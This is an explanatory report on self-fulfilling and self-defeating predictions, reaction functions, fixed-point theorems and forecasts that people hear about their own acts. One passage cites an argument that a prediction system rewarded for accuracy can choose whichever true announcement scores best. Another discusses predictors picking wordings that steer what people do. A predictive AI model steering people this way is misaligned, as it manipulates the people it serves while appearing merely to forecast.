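# Fixed-point predictions and self-defeating forecasts of a person's own behaviour

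## Why telling someone a prediction can change what they do

People sometimes change their behaviour because they hear a prediction about it. Suppose a man knows a walker well enough to predict that she will turn left at the next fork. He tells her so, and she turns right. His prediction was correct for the case where he kept quiet, but it didn't account for how hearing it would affect her.

The *predictor* is whoever or whatever forecasts the act, such as a person, a computer program, or the perfect forecaster in a philosopher's thought experiment. The *agent* is the person or machine whose act the predictor forecasts. The *private prediction* is what the predictor believes the agent will do, whether or not anyone else learns of it. The *announcement* is the prediction as the agent receives it. The two can differ, most obviously when the predictor lies. They can also differ because the predictor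 foresees the agent's reaction. If a man knows that the walker will turn right when told "left", he privately predicts "right" even while saying "left".

A person can learn of a prediction without being told it in words. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurer who looks at a driver's terrible record and immediately refuses collision cover. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurer expects another serious accident, and may prove the insurer wrong by driving more carefully. Scriven argues that publishing a prediction can undermine it only when a listener who has the motive and the means to act differently understands it.

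The agent's *reaction function* f maps each announcement x to f(x), what the agent does after hearing x. An announcement x is a *fixed point* if f(x) = x, meaning the agent does what it says. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define the same thing from the predictor's side: a prediction is a fixed point if it accurately reflects the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster has made it. A predictor who has found a fixed point can therefore say what he expects and be right. At the fork, f(left) = right, so "left" is not a fixed point for the walker. Whether she has one depends on what she would do on hearing "right", which we don't yet know.

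### Two acts, four reaction functions

With two possible acts and two possible announcements, there are only four rules the walker could be following.

| Reaction function | After hearing "left" | After hearing "right" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left | one: "left" |
| Always right | right | right | one: "right" |
| Do as told | left | right | two: "left" and "right" |
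| Do the opposite | right | left | none |

An agent who always goes left whatever she is told, perhaps because she lives that way, is easy to predict, and so is one who always goes right. If an agent does as she is told, such as a hiker without a map who takes any confident remark for advice, either announcement will come true, so the predictor can't use accuracy to choose between them.

Both announcements are false for the agent who does the opposite, as reading along her row proves. More knowledge would not help the predictor, who may already know exactly what she will do after each announcement. He could write down the correct answer and show it to her once she has turned (a *sealed prediction*), but he cannot tell her beforehand.

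A forecast can defeat itself even when people respond to it sensibly rather than out of spite. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If forecasters put the chance of many cases above one half, policy makers impose social distancing, and few cases follow. If forecasters put it at one half or lower, policy makers do nothing, and many cases follow. No forecast of the case numbers can therefore be right.

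*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models four types of people, similar to the four rows, who must decide whether to contribute to a common good. Some always contribute, some never do, "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Palacio-Vera gives bank runs as an example of a situation full of trackers and traffic jams as an example of one full of hermits. The match is inexact because a hermit reacts to what he expects everyone else to do, whereas the walker reacts to a forecast of her own act.

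A predictor can fail in more ways when the person has more options. With three paths there are 27 possible reaction functions, and 8 of them have no fixed point, because the walker can falsify each of the three announcements by taking either of the other two paths (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). In one of these eight, she always takes the next path along from the one she hears named. These counts don't show how many people follow each rule.

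### True anyway, or true because announced

The reaction function leaves out what the agent does if she hears no prediction. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) adds silence to the function's inputs as an empty answer and uses its effect as a no-information baseline. This baseline distinguishes fixed-point predictions that would have come true unannounced from those that come true only because the predictor announced them.

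A *self-fulfilling prediction* comes true because the predictor announced it, and would not have come true otherwise. A *self-defeating prediction* would have come true had the predictor kept it private, and fails because he announced it. If the walker would go left when nobody speaks to her, the possibilities are these:

| Reaction function | Announcing "left" | Announcing "right" |
|---|---|---|
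| Always left | true, told or not | false, told or not |
| Always right | self-defeating | self-fulfilling |
| Do as told | true, told or not | self-fulfilling |
| Do the opposite | self-defeating | false, told or not |

The odd case is "always right", in which the walker goes left if nobody speaks to her but goes right after any remark about her route, perhaps to get away from the man making it. "You will turn right" comes true because he said it, although a remark about the weather might have had the same effect. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, would exclude this case because people must react to the content of a prediction. Harel imagines a scientist who forecasts how many newspaper reports on scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the forecast because its author is well known, without judging whether it is true, and their reports bring the total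 up to the predicted figure. Harel also requires that the people who react believe the prediction. Wheat growers meet this requirement when they believe a forecast that the price will fall, plant something else and so keep the price up (an example Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck). A walker who turns right out of contrariness seems not to meet it, since she need never have believed that she would turn left. For the problem at the fork to arise, she only has to hear the prediction and react.

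The best-known self-fulfilling case is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes the fictitious Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton defines such a prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. The word "false" plays the same role as the baseline at the fork, because the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton mentions the opposite case, which he calls a "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

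Sometimes no fact may settle whether the first belief was false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceful before the attack. Biggs therefore asks what would have happened if the police had held back, and widens Merton's "false" to "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if replacing it would have produced a different reality. Biggs also narrows the concept by requiring that at least some of those involved mistake the cause, as depositors do when they conclude that the bank was failing all along. The definition above has no such condition, so it can include a walker who does as she is told and knows that this is why she turned right.

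Writers use these terms differently. Heitzig applies "self-fulfilling" to every fixed point, meaning any answer that still holds once someone has read it. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast "self-defeating" whenever it fails to match the outcome it leads to, which would include the simple mistake of telling a walker who always goes left that she will go right. This report uses both words in their narrower senses and uses "fixed point" for Heitzig's broader one.

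Whether a forecast caused the outcome it predicted affects what its success proves. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, considers an economist who uses worthless theories to forecast that Smith's bank will collapse, and publishes the forecast. Customers panic and the bank collapses. The strength of an observation's support for a hypothesis is usually measured by dividing the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here publication was enough to bring the bank down whether or not the theories were right, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the collapse is no evidence for the theories. Kopec also points out that if the bank had been going to fail anyway, the forecast would not count as self-fulfilling in the traditional sense, no matter how many customers rushed to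 withdraw their money.

Kopec calls a prediction weakly self-fulfilling if announcing it raises the probability of the event. In one example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to decide. Jones wins only if all ten coins fall his way, a 1 in 1,024 chance. An analyst then forecasts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Jones is now as likely to win as Smith was before. The broadcast did not guarantee this switch, because Jones might have won without it and might still lose, but it made his win far more probable.

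All these definitions depend on a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which Harel objects that scientists can never observe. Harel instead compares how accurate a theory's predictions were in an earlier period with how accurate they are once people react to them. This is reasonable for wheat prices, which can be forecast every year, but a walker may reach a given fork only once. In her case, the best evidence is probably the predictor's record with sealed predictions. If he has been right about her on many similar occasions when she heard nothing beforehand, it is fair to conclude that she would have gone left, as he predicted, had he not told her.

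### From social forecasts to a single chooser

Early work on this question was about how groups react to predictions. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts could not be both public and correct. Twenty years later, Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and argued that the phenomenon occurs only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Two 1954 papers, one by Herbert Simon and the other Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered pessimists such as Morgenstern by proving that, under certain conditions, a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast. In 1965 Scriven considered an individual who wants to prove the predictor wrong, and argued that such a person can sometimes defeat even an unannounced prediction.

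Together, these works imply that the predictor must first learn the agent's reaction function, which takes more than learning what the agent will do. At the fork, he needs to know what the walker would do after hearing "left" and what she would do after hearing "right", though she will hear at most one of them. Palacio-Vera observes that for public forecasts, in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct announcement may exist that the forecaster never finds.

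He then has to look for a prediction that will still be correct after the person reacts to it. With two possible acts, this takes two checks. If more than one prediction passes, he must choose between them. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct if announced. Whoever picks the number therefore sets her company's chance of success, and nothing in her question is a reason to prefer one over the other. The man at the fork has the same problem if the walker takes whichever path he announces.

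The search may also find no prediction that would stay true once she heard it, as with the walker who does the opposite of what she is told. The predictor can then keep quiet, seal his prediction until she has turned, tell her something he knows to be false, or write the answer in a language she cannot read. His private prediction may be correct in each case, but she does not learn it in time to act on it.

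## Searching for an announcement that will come true

A predictor who can work out how the agent would react to any announcement can look for a fixed point, an announcement that will come true once the agent has heard it, before he speaks. Yuret's *prediction determinism and free will* (2006) describes this search using a train-station monitor that shows people what they will be doing five minutes later. The station exists inside a deterministic computer simulation, an idea Yuret credits to the computer scientist Gary Drescher, so the programmer can run a second copy ahead to see the future. One run isn't enough, because what a traveller does depends on what she sees on the monitor. The programmer therefore makes several films, perhaps one in which she boards the train and one in which she doesn't, runs the simulation forward with each on the screen, and then shows her the one that comes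 true.

For a finite list of acts, the procedure is:

1. Write one announcement for each act the agent could take.
2. For each announcement, put a model of the agent in the state she is in now, give it the announcement, and run it until it acts.
3. Compare the act with the announcement.
4. Keep the announcements that match.

If the model is accurate and the list is complete, the announcements left at the end are all of the agent's fixed points. A list of n acts takes n runs, each with a fresh copy of the model, because an agent who has already heard one prediction may react differently to the next. A program can be copied for each run, but a person can't unhear a prediction, so the predictor has to infer most of her reactions from how she and people like her have behaved before.

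Suppose a host wants to tell his guest what she will drink. If he says nothing, she will have tea. She dislikes being thought a creature of habit, so if he says "tea" she will have coffee. If he says "coffee", she likes the idea and has coffee. If he says "water", she still has her usual tea.

| Host's announcement | What the guest drinks | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | tea | |
| "Tea" | coffee | no |
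| "Coffee" | coffee | yes |
| "Water" | tea | no |

The host's private prediction is tea. Announcing "tea" would be self-defeating, but announcing "coffee" would be self-fulfilling. Once he decides to say "coffee", his private prediction changes to coffee, so he isn't lying when he says it.

### Correcting the prediction step by step

The host might hope to save work by correcting his prediction instead of trying every announcement. He starts with "tea", works out what the guest would do on hearing it, replaces "tea" with the result, and repeats until the result stops changing. With this guest he succeeds after two runs, because "tea" leads to coffee and "coffee" leads to coffee.

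A second guest would drink coffee on hearing "tea", tea on hearing "coffee", and water on hearing "water" (perhaps because it reminds her that she is trying to cut down on caffeine). If the host starts with "tea" and keeps correcting his announcement to match her response, he will alternate between "coffee" and "tea" forever. If he checks all three announcements instead, he will find that "water" would come true.

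*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes the same kind of correction inside an imagined forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic. The machine models a copy of itself, which models another copy, and each layer predicts what would happen if the layer below announced its prediction. According to the essay, every layer brings the machine one step closer to a fixed point. This is true for the first guest, but for the second, adding layers brings the machine no closer.

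Of the 27 possible reaction functions for three acts, 19 have at least one fixed point, and correction starting from "tea" reaches one in 17 of them. It fails for the other two, which are the second guest's rule and the same rule with coffee and water swapped. The gap widens as the list grows. With ten acts, if every reaction function is equally likely, a full search finds a fixed point about 65% of the time and correction about 37% of the time. With very long lists, the chance for a full search settles near 63%, while the chance for correction falls towards zero. Correction does worse because a chain of corrections must eventually return to an act already in it, and it has found a fixed point only if that act is the last one in the chain. Longer lists tend to produce longer chains, which have more earlier acts to return to instead.

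A predictor whose corrections go round in a circle therefore can't conclude that no announcement would come true. Broadview Press' *15.7 Free Will* (2011), a supplement to a philosophy textbook, describes a case in which none would. A super-psychologist writes a "Book of Life" for a man named Fred Schmidlap, which predicts that he will wear green socks on Tuesday. Fred reads it on Monday and, to annoy the psychologist, wears pink. The psychologist could add that Fred, having read the book, will perversely wear pink, but Fred would then see that pink is the real prediction and wear green. No book can be correct about Fred's socks because he would falsify any prediction about them. The second guest's host goes round in the same circle, but he has a true announcement available.

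### Different words for the same prediction

So far we have assumed one announcement for each act, but a predictor can word the same prediction in many ways, and the agent may react differently to each. "You'll have coffee" may annoy a guest who would happily accept "You'll have coffee, I've just made a pot." A commenter on *Fixed points and free will*, an essay about whether a deterministic agent can always be told what it will do, suggests that a perfect predictor could search through possible sentences until it found one that would come true when announced.

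The procedure hardly changes. The list now contains messages, several of them for each act, and a message passes if the agent who receives it does the act it predicts. Suppose, to get a rough idea of how much this helps, that each message is equally likely to lead to any of the acts, whatever the other messages lead to. With n acts and k wordings for each, the predictor tries nk messages, and each fails with probability 1 − 1/n. The chance that they all fail is

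(1 − 1/n)^(nk).

With two acts and one wording each, the chance of no fixed point is (1/2)² = 1/4, as in the walker's table, where one row in four has none. With five wordings each, it falls to (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. With three acts and five wordings each, it is about 0.2%.

These figures are too optimistic for most real agents, because two sentences with the same meaning usually get similar reactions. If the guest reacts the same way to all five wordings of "tea", and the same way to all five of "coffee", the chance of failure is still 1/4. A contrary agent works out which act the message predicts and does something else, so a thousand ways of saying "coffee" all fail. The psychologist's longer entry about Fred failed for this reason. New wordings help only with an agent who responds to something besides the meaning, such as the tone, the order in which she hears things, or whether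 there is already a pot on the table.

Trying many wordings also makes a false match more likely if the model of the agent has errors. Suppose that there are two acts, that the agent is contrary, and that the predictor's model gets each of her reactions wrong one time in ten, independently. Each error is a false match, because the model predicts that she will comply when she won't. With one wording for each act, the predictor has a 19% chance of finding at least one false match. With five wordings for each act, the chance is 65%. The more wordings he tries, the more likely he is to choose an announcement that comes true in his model but not in reality. A predictor who has found one success among many failures should check it by a method that doesn't share the model's errors before he relies on it.

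### Whether the predictor has to simulate himself

One objection to the whole procedure is that it seems to require endless simulation. The guest will react to what the host tells her, which depends on his simulation, so to simulate her reaction he would have to simulate himself simulating her, and so on. Another commenter on *Fixed points and free will* bases the objection on size. A person reacting to a simulator's output is part of a system that includes the simulator. That system is larger than the simulator, so the simulator can't compute what the system will do.

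Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, makes a similar point about the order of the calculation. Someone who has to predict what a computer program will do, and then give the program his prediction as its input, may try to simulate it. But the simulation needs the same input, which is the prediction he is trying to calculate. He would first have to predict his own prediction, and that would give him new information, so he would have to revise his prediction again.

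The reply is that the host can find out what the guest would do after hearing an announcement without knowing whether he will make it. He runs the model once with the guest and a card marked "tea", then again with the guest and a card marked "coffee". Neither run includes the host, so nothing in the model has to be as large as the host or his computer. He chooses which card to announce only after comparing the results.

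Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, uses the same device in a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A benefactor offers a player two boxes. The smaller holds $1,000. The larger holds $1 million if he has predicted that she will take only that box, and nothing if he has predicted that she will take both. The larger box is usually opaque. Drescher points out that because the player can't see the simulation's result before she chooses, the benefactor doesn't have to simulate his own simulation.

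In the stranger version, both boxes are transparent. The benefactor simulates the player, tentatively assuming she sees $1 million in the larger box. If the simulated player takes only that box, the benefactor puts the money in it. If she takes both, he leaves the larger box empty. The visible money serves as an announcement, which he has tested before knowing whether he would make it. If the real player finds the larger box empty, she can't prove him wrong by taking it alone out of spite, because he predicted what she would do on seeing the million.

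The reply doesn't show that there is always an announcement that will come true. Ismael describes a box that flashes red when it receives the prediction "green", and green when it receives "red". Like the walker who does the opposite, it makes either announcement false. But the predictor can find that out by checking each announcement once, so his calculation ends. Ismael is right that he can't first work out what the box will do and then report it, as an astronomer does with an eclipse. He has to propose an announcement and check whether it would come true.

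The philosopher Stephen Maitzen, answering a reader's question for AskPhilosophers (2012), raises a different regress, in the content of the message. A demon tells a man that it has predicted his lunch. Maitzen argues that once the man has heard this, the demon has really told him that it has predicted his lunch given that he has heard the first statement. That is a different piece of information, and telling the man about it produces a third, and so on. Maitzen doubts that anyone can understand the story well enough to say what follows from it.

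A predictor can avoid this regress by predicting only what the man will have for lunch. "You will have a cheese sandwich" is true if he has a cheese sandwich, and it doesn't have to describe how the predictor allowed for his hearing it. The man may well think about that ("it must have known I'd hear this, so..."), but he will do only a finite amount of this thinking before he eats, and an accurate model of him will reproduce it.

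The reply to the self-simulation objection works only if the card in the model includes everything about the announcement that will reach the agent. Suppose the guest treats a long pause as a sign that her host is unsure of himself, and the pause lengthens with each run of the model. Then each run changes the message she receives. The host can fix this by writing the result on a real card and having someone hand it to her at noon, however long the search took.

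Finding a card that will come true is harder if the guest can ask about it. If she asks "Why coffee?" and her choice depends on the answer, a model that includes only her and the card can't predict her choice, because it lacks the host's answer. The host can decide beforehand how he will answer each question she might ask, and test the card together with those answers, but in a real conversation there are soon too many possibilities to list.

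The reply fails outright if the agent can reproduce the predictor's calculation. Scriven imagines a contrary person doing this when nobody tells her the prediction. To work out how she would respond to any message, the predictor would then have to simulate her simulation of him, which contains his simulation of her, and so on.

### Choosing among several true announcements

A third guest drinks whatever her host says she will drink. As with the walker who does as she is told, any prediction he makes will come true, so accuracy gives him no reason to choose one over another. He can base his choice on having run out of milk, or on the profit he makes from selling coffee, and still tell her the truth, but he is then deciding what she drinks by predicting it.

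Ismael gives a pure case of this freedom. Someone asks an oracle that displays its answers on a screen, "Is the answer to this question that is about to appear on the screen 'yes'?" The oracle will be correct whether it displays "yes" or "no", so if the two answers would have different effects on the world, it can pick the one whose effects it prefers. A predictor rewarded for accuracy can similarly pick the fixed point on which it expects to score best, and *Predictors as Agents* argues that this is how a system built only to predict could come to act like an agent.

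Adding more wordings makes it more likely that the predictor can find a true announcement, but it also gives him more control over what the agent does. Suppose again that each message is equally likely to lead to either of two acts. With one wording for each act, he can bring about whichever act he likes only if both announcements would come true, which has a probability of 1/4. With five wordings for each, the chance that at least one wording of "tea" leads to tea is 31/32, and the same goes for coffee, so he can produce either act about 94% of the time.

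The commenter who suggested searching through sentences thought the result would look "a lot more like coercion than prediction", and added that it would be easy to predict what someone will do while holding them at gunpoint. But an announcement can change what someone does without being manipulative. The first guest has coffee instead of tea because her host spoke, but "coffee" was the only true announcement on his list, and he may not care what she drinks. He could still have kept quiet. The third guest's host picks the drink first and then says whatever will get her to drink it, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

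A cautious predictor could make only announcements that don't change what the agent would have done anyway. The commenter seems to have wanted something like this, a way of telling the prediction without swaying the outcome. If the third guest would have had tea when left alone, the rule allows the host to announce only "tea". For the first guest, no announcement on the list passes, so the host has to find a new wording or say nothing. The rule is harder to apply when the agent has asked for a prediction, because she may read something into a refusal, and then there is no neutral silence to compare the announcement with.

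Even this rule allows some bad announcements. A gunman who tells a seated woman "You will stay in that chair" is making a true prediction, and she might have stayed there anyway. Threats can pass the search as easily as friendly remarks, so a predictor who wants to avoid coercion has to exclude threats from his list of messages before searching. Yuret also excludes such cases, reasoning that a creator who forced people to obey his prophecies would interfere with their free will.

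Deception is harder to spot than a threat, but the host can test for it. He can add to his announcement, "I tried ten sentences on a model of you, and this is one that gets you to drink coffee", and run the model again. If the guest would still have coffee, he didn't need to hide from her how he chose the sentence. If she would now have tea, the original sentence worked only because she didn't know why he had picked it. Such reliance on concealment seems a better sign of manipulation than the size of the effect, but threats need the separate rule because they can work even when their purpose is open.

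### Goldman's book of life

*Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, contains the best-known story about a man who reads predictions of his own acts. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints the central passage. In the story, Goldman finds a dusty library book titled with his own name. Its account of his childhood matches his memories and brings back others he had forgotten. He turns to the present day and reads, under 2:36 p.m., that he discovers the book on the shelf. The clock shows 3:03, and the entry for that time is "He is reading me", written three times.

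He decides to prove the book wrong. The entry for eighteen minutes later is "He is reading this sentence", so he closes the book to avoid reading that sentence at that time. After a while he opens it again at an earlier part, which seems safe, and becomes absorbed in an old memory. When he next notices the time, it is 3:21. He misremembers the entry as being for 3:19 and thinks he has already won. He opens the book to check, turns a couple of pages too many, and reads "He is reading this sentence" while it is still 3:21, the time given for the entry.

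Most of the entries in such a book are easy to get right, for an author who knows enough. Those that Goldman never sees in advance are sealed predictions, so his reaction can't make them false. The entry for 3:03 describes the reading of it, so anyone who reads it at 3:03 makes it true. The entry for 3:21 is harder, because Goldman reads it eighteen minutes early, wants it to be false, and can easily make it false. It comes true anyway, because he drifts into a reverie and misremembers the time. A reaction function gives what the agent does, which may not be what he intends. An author who knew that Goldman would make this mistake could safely write the entry, although a reader with an alarm clock would have refuted it.

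The pages about Goldman's childhood also matter, because they send him into the reverie. If the author rewrote them, Goldman might stay alert and win, so the author can't test the entry for 3:21 by itself. He has to test the whole book as one long message. If a day's entries contain a hundred yes-or-no predictions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible books, or about 10³⁰, even without changes in wording. Searching them all is possible in principle but not in practice. And if two different books would both come true, the author decides how Goldman's life goes by choosing which one to put on the shelf.

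As Futility Closet reports it, Goldman's story is meant only to make it believable that our own world could be determined. It describes a determined world that contains correct predictions of people's acts and still looks very much like ours. One reader and one correct book are enough for that purpose, but they don't guarantee that a correct book exists for every reader. No correct book exists for Fred Schmidlap, for example.

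A reviewer of *De Libero Arbitrio*, a later thought experiment about free will, objects that a reliable predictor would take into account the reader's wish to falsify its predictions, and so should still predict him correctly. The reviewer adds that Goldman addresses the point. The objection is sound for a reader like Goldman, since the book's author can know that such a reader will try to refute the book and fail. It fails for Fred because the psychologist already knows about Fred's wish, and can deduce from it that Fred will wear pink if the entry he reads is "green", and green if it is "pink".

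## Announcing a probability instead of a single act

A predictor who can't truthfully tell the walker which way she will turn may still be able to tell her how likely she is to turn left. "There's a 60% chance that you'll go left" is compatible with her turning either way. Even a walker who does the opposite of what she hears can have a fixed point, meaning an announced probability that is still correct after she hears it, provided her chance of turning left changes gradually as the announced probability changes.

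The reaction function f now takes p, the announced probability that she will turn left, and gives f(p), the probability that she turns left after hearing it. A fixed point is still an announcement with f(p) = p. A single turn can't show whether "60%" was true, so we test whether the predictor is *calibrated*, meaning that over the many occasions when he announces 60%, she turns left about 60% of the time.

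Suppose that when the walker hears she will go left with probability p, she goes left with probability f(p) = 1 − p. If the predictor announces either act as certain, she does the other, as before. But if he announces a 50% chance that she will go left, she does so half the time, so his forecast is correct.

### Why a gradual reaction has a fixed point

A reaction function is *continuous* if its graph has no jumps, so a small enough change in the announcement makes only a small change in the behaviour. Every continuous function from the interval [0,1] to itself has at least one fixed point. The proof uses the gap between reaction and announcement, g(p) = f(p) − p.

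1. At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability.
2. At p = 1 the gap is f(1) − 1, which can't be positive because no probability exceeds 1.
3. Since f is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is at or above zero at one end of an interval and at or below zero at the other must equal zero somewhere in between (or at an end). At that point f(p) = p.

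*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that affect what they predict, illustrates the same argument with a square that has the announcements along the bottom and the reactions up the side. The true announcements lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right side that stays inside the square must touch that diagonal.

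Take a walker with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. She turns left 90% of the time if she hears that she has no chance of doing so, and 40% of the time if she hears that it is certain. Setting p = 0.9 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.9, so her only fixed point is 0.6. The predictor can also reach it by correcting his announcement step by step, starting here from 0.9:

| Announcement tested | Probability that she turns left | Announcement minus 0.6 |
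|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.675 | −0.15 |
| 0.675 | 0.5625 | +0.075 |
| 0.5625 | 0.61875 | −0.0375 |
| 0.61875 | 0.590625 | +0.01875 |

Each correction overshoots, but by half as much as the one before, because the slope of f is −0.5. After ten corrections the error is about 0.0003.

Correction works here because a change in the announced probability changes her own probability of acting by a smaller amount. With f(p) = 1 − p, the slope is −1, and a predictor who starts at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar condition for machine-learning models that are repeatedly retrained on data that their own predictions have altered. If the data shift little enough when the model changes, and the measure of error is well behaved, retraining converges to a single stable model, and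 the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

For two acts, a safer method works for any continuous reaction. The predictor first tests how she would react to an announced probability of 0.5 that she will turn left. If she would turn left more than half the time, a fixed point lies above 0.5, and if less, one lies below. He then tests the middle of that half and keeps halving in the same way. Ten tests narrow the fixed point to an interval about a thousandth wide. Each test takes more work than when he was announcing acts, because he has to run the model many times to estimate a frequency, or work out the probability in some other way.

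The number of fixed points depends on which way the agent reacts to the forecast. If raising the announced probability never makes the act more likely, as with both of these walkers, g always decreases and can cross zero only once. If raising it makes the act more likely, there may be several fixed points, as with Heitzig's founder, for whom both 0.1 and 0.9 would be correct.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has two simple models of how a forecast changes the chance of an event. Let q be the chance if no forecast affects it. Under *drift*, the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast:

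f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the pull. As long as α is below 1, the only fixed point is p = q, so a predictor who knows q can simply announce it. A predictor who has q badly wrong may not find out. With q = 0.3 and α = 0.9, a forecast of 80% produces an event that happens 75% of the time, and he looks nearly calibrated.

Under *reversion*, an extreme forecast pulls the chance back towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the forecasters say she can't lose:

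f(p) = 0.5s + (1 − s)q, with s = 4(p − 0.5)².

If her chance would otherwise be 90%, announcing 90% lowers it to about 64%. The forecast that comes true is about 78%.

With three or more acts, the announcement is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. For three acts, each such list is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty of one act. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set in ordinary n-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a triangle or a solid ball.) The lists of probabilities for any finite number of acts form such a set.

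The walker described earlier has three paths and always takes the one after the path she hears named. If she instead hears the probabilities (a, b, c), imagines drawing a path with those chances, and takes the one after it, her own probabilities are (c, a, b). These match the announcement only when each path has probability one third. *Fixed points and free will* compares this situation to rock-paper-scissors, which has an equilibrium only if players may randomize their moves. Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point. Repeated halving in the simple form above no longer works either, because an announcement can be too high for one path and too low for another, which leaves no single direction in which to adjust it.

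### Two proofs from 1954

Economists first applied these theorems to groups. A published election poll may create a *bandwagon effect*, drawing voters to the expected winner, or an *underdog effect*, drawing them to the expected loser. Simon asked whether a pollster who knew about these effects could publish a forecast that the result would confirm. Grunberg and Modigliani asked the same question about the price of a commodity. Suppliers act on the price they expect, and a published forecast changes their expectations, so the forecast P helps determine the market price p. This gives p = R(P), where R is the market's reaction function.

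Both papers assumed that the reaction is continuous and that the quantity stays within bounds. A vote share always lies between 0 and 100%, but bounds on a price have to be assumed. Under these conditions, both proved that at least one forecast equals the outcome it leads to. Neither proved that there is only one such forecast, or that a forecaster will find it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society publicly is predicting it privately, since someone who knows how the public would react to every possible forecast can work out which one to publish.

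Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but would win 0.62 − 0.2P if a pollster published a forecast P, because some voters sympathise with whoever seems to be losing. If the pollster publishes 54%, she gets 51.2%. The forecast is correct only if P = 0.62 − 0.2P, which gives P = 0.62/1.2, or about 51.7%. Here P is a predicted share of the vote rather than a probability, but the proof is the same because both lie between 0 and 1.

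Voters may know that the pollster has adjusted the figure for their reaction. Scriven points out that knowing this gives an underdog voter no reason to ignore the figure, because the pollster has already allowed for the chance that voters will ignore it.

### Voters who jump at 50%

Scriven nevertheless thinks that Simon and others have described the result too broadly. In a two-way race, voters may care mostly about who is forecast to win, so their behaviour may change abruptly when the forecast crosses 50%. Suppose a candidate gets 53% of the vote if her forecast share is 50% or less, but 47% if it is higher, because some of her supporters defect once they think she is safe. No forecast can then be right, since every forecast up to 50% is too low and every higher one is too high. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because her vote share doesn't vary continuously with the forecast.

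A jump doesn't always rule out a correct forecast. If few enough supporters defected that the candidate still got 51% after a forecast of victory, the pollster could publish 51% and be right. Scriven rules this out by requiring the group of defectors to be large enough to overturn her majority.

One could also reply that voters have different thresholds. Some supporters might relax at 49.5% and others only at 50.8%. If the six-point fall is spread evenly over forecasts from 49% to 51%, the graph has a steep slope instead of a jump, and there is a fixed point at exactly 50%. Simon's theorem then holds, but the only forecast that comes true is a dead heat, which doesn't tell anyone who will win. Whether voters' thresholds are spread out like this is also an empirical question, since newspapers report who is ahead and many voters may hear only that.

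Scriven's other objection is about two things the pollster knows and the voters don't: how they would vote without a forecast, and how a forecast changes their vote. A rich opponent can buy a second poll, learn both facts and act on them. If this opponent can shift enough votes after any forecast, and wants only to prove the pollster wrong, adding him to the reaction function doesn't help, because he causes the jump in it. Simon's result is therefore safest for large groups in which no one person has both the wish and the power to defeat the forecast.

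### Counting votes and acts

Other critics object to the assumption of continuity. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist Barrow defended his claim that Simon's argument is invalid, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices." People vote for one candidate or the other, so a candidate can't receive half a vote.

Barrow is right that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to whole votes, but for a large electorate we can do nearly as well without it. Let the forecast be k votes out of N, and let f(k) be the number of votes that follow. Take the largest k for which f(k) is at least k. One exists because f(0) can't be negative. If this k is N, the forecast is exactly right, because nobody can get more than N votes. If it is smaller, a forecast of k + 1 is too high, so f(k + 1) is at most k. Suppose that changing the forecast by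 one vote never changes the result by more than d votes. Then f(k) is at most k + d, so the forecast k is wrong by no more than d votes.

In the election above, raising the forecast by one vote lowers the result by a fifth of a vote before rounding, so d is 1 and some forecast is right to within one vote. With a single walker and a yes-or-no announcement, N is 1, and even a wrong announcement is within one act of the result. Barrow's objection therefore matters much more for individuals than for the elections Simon wrote about.

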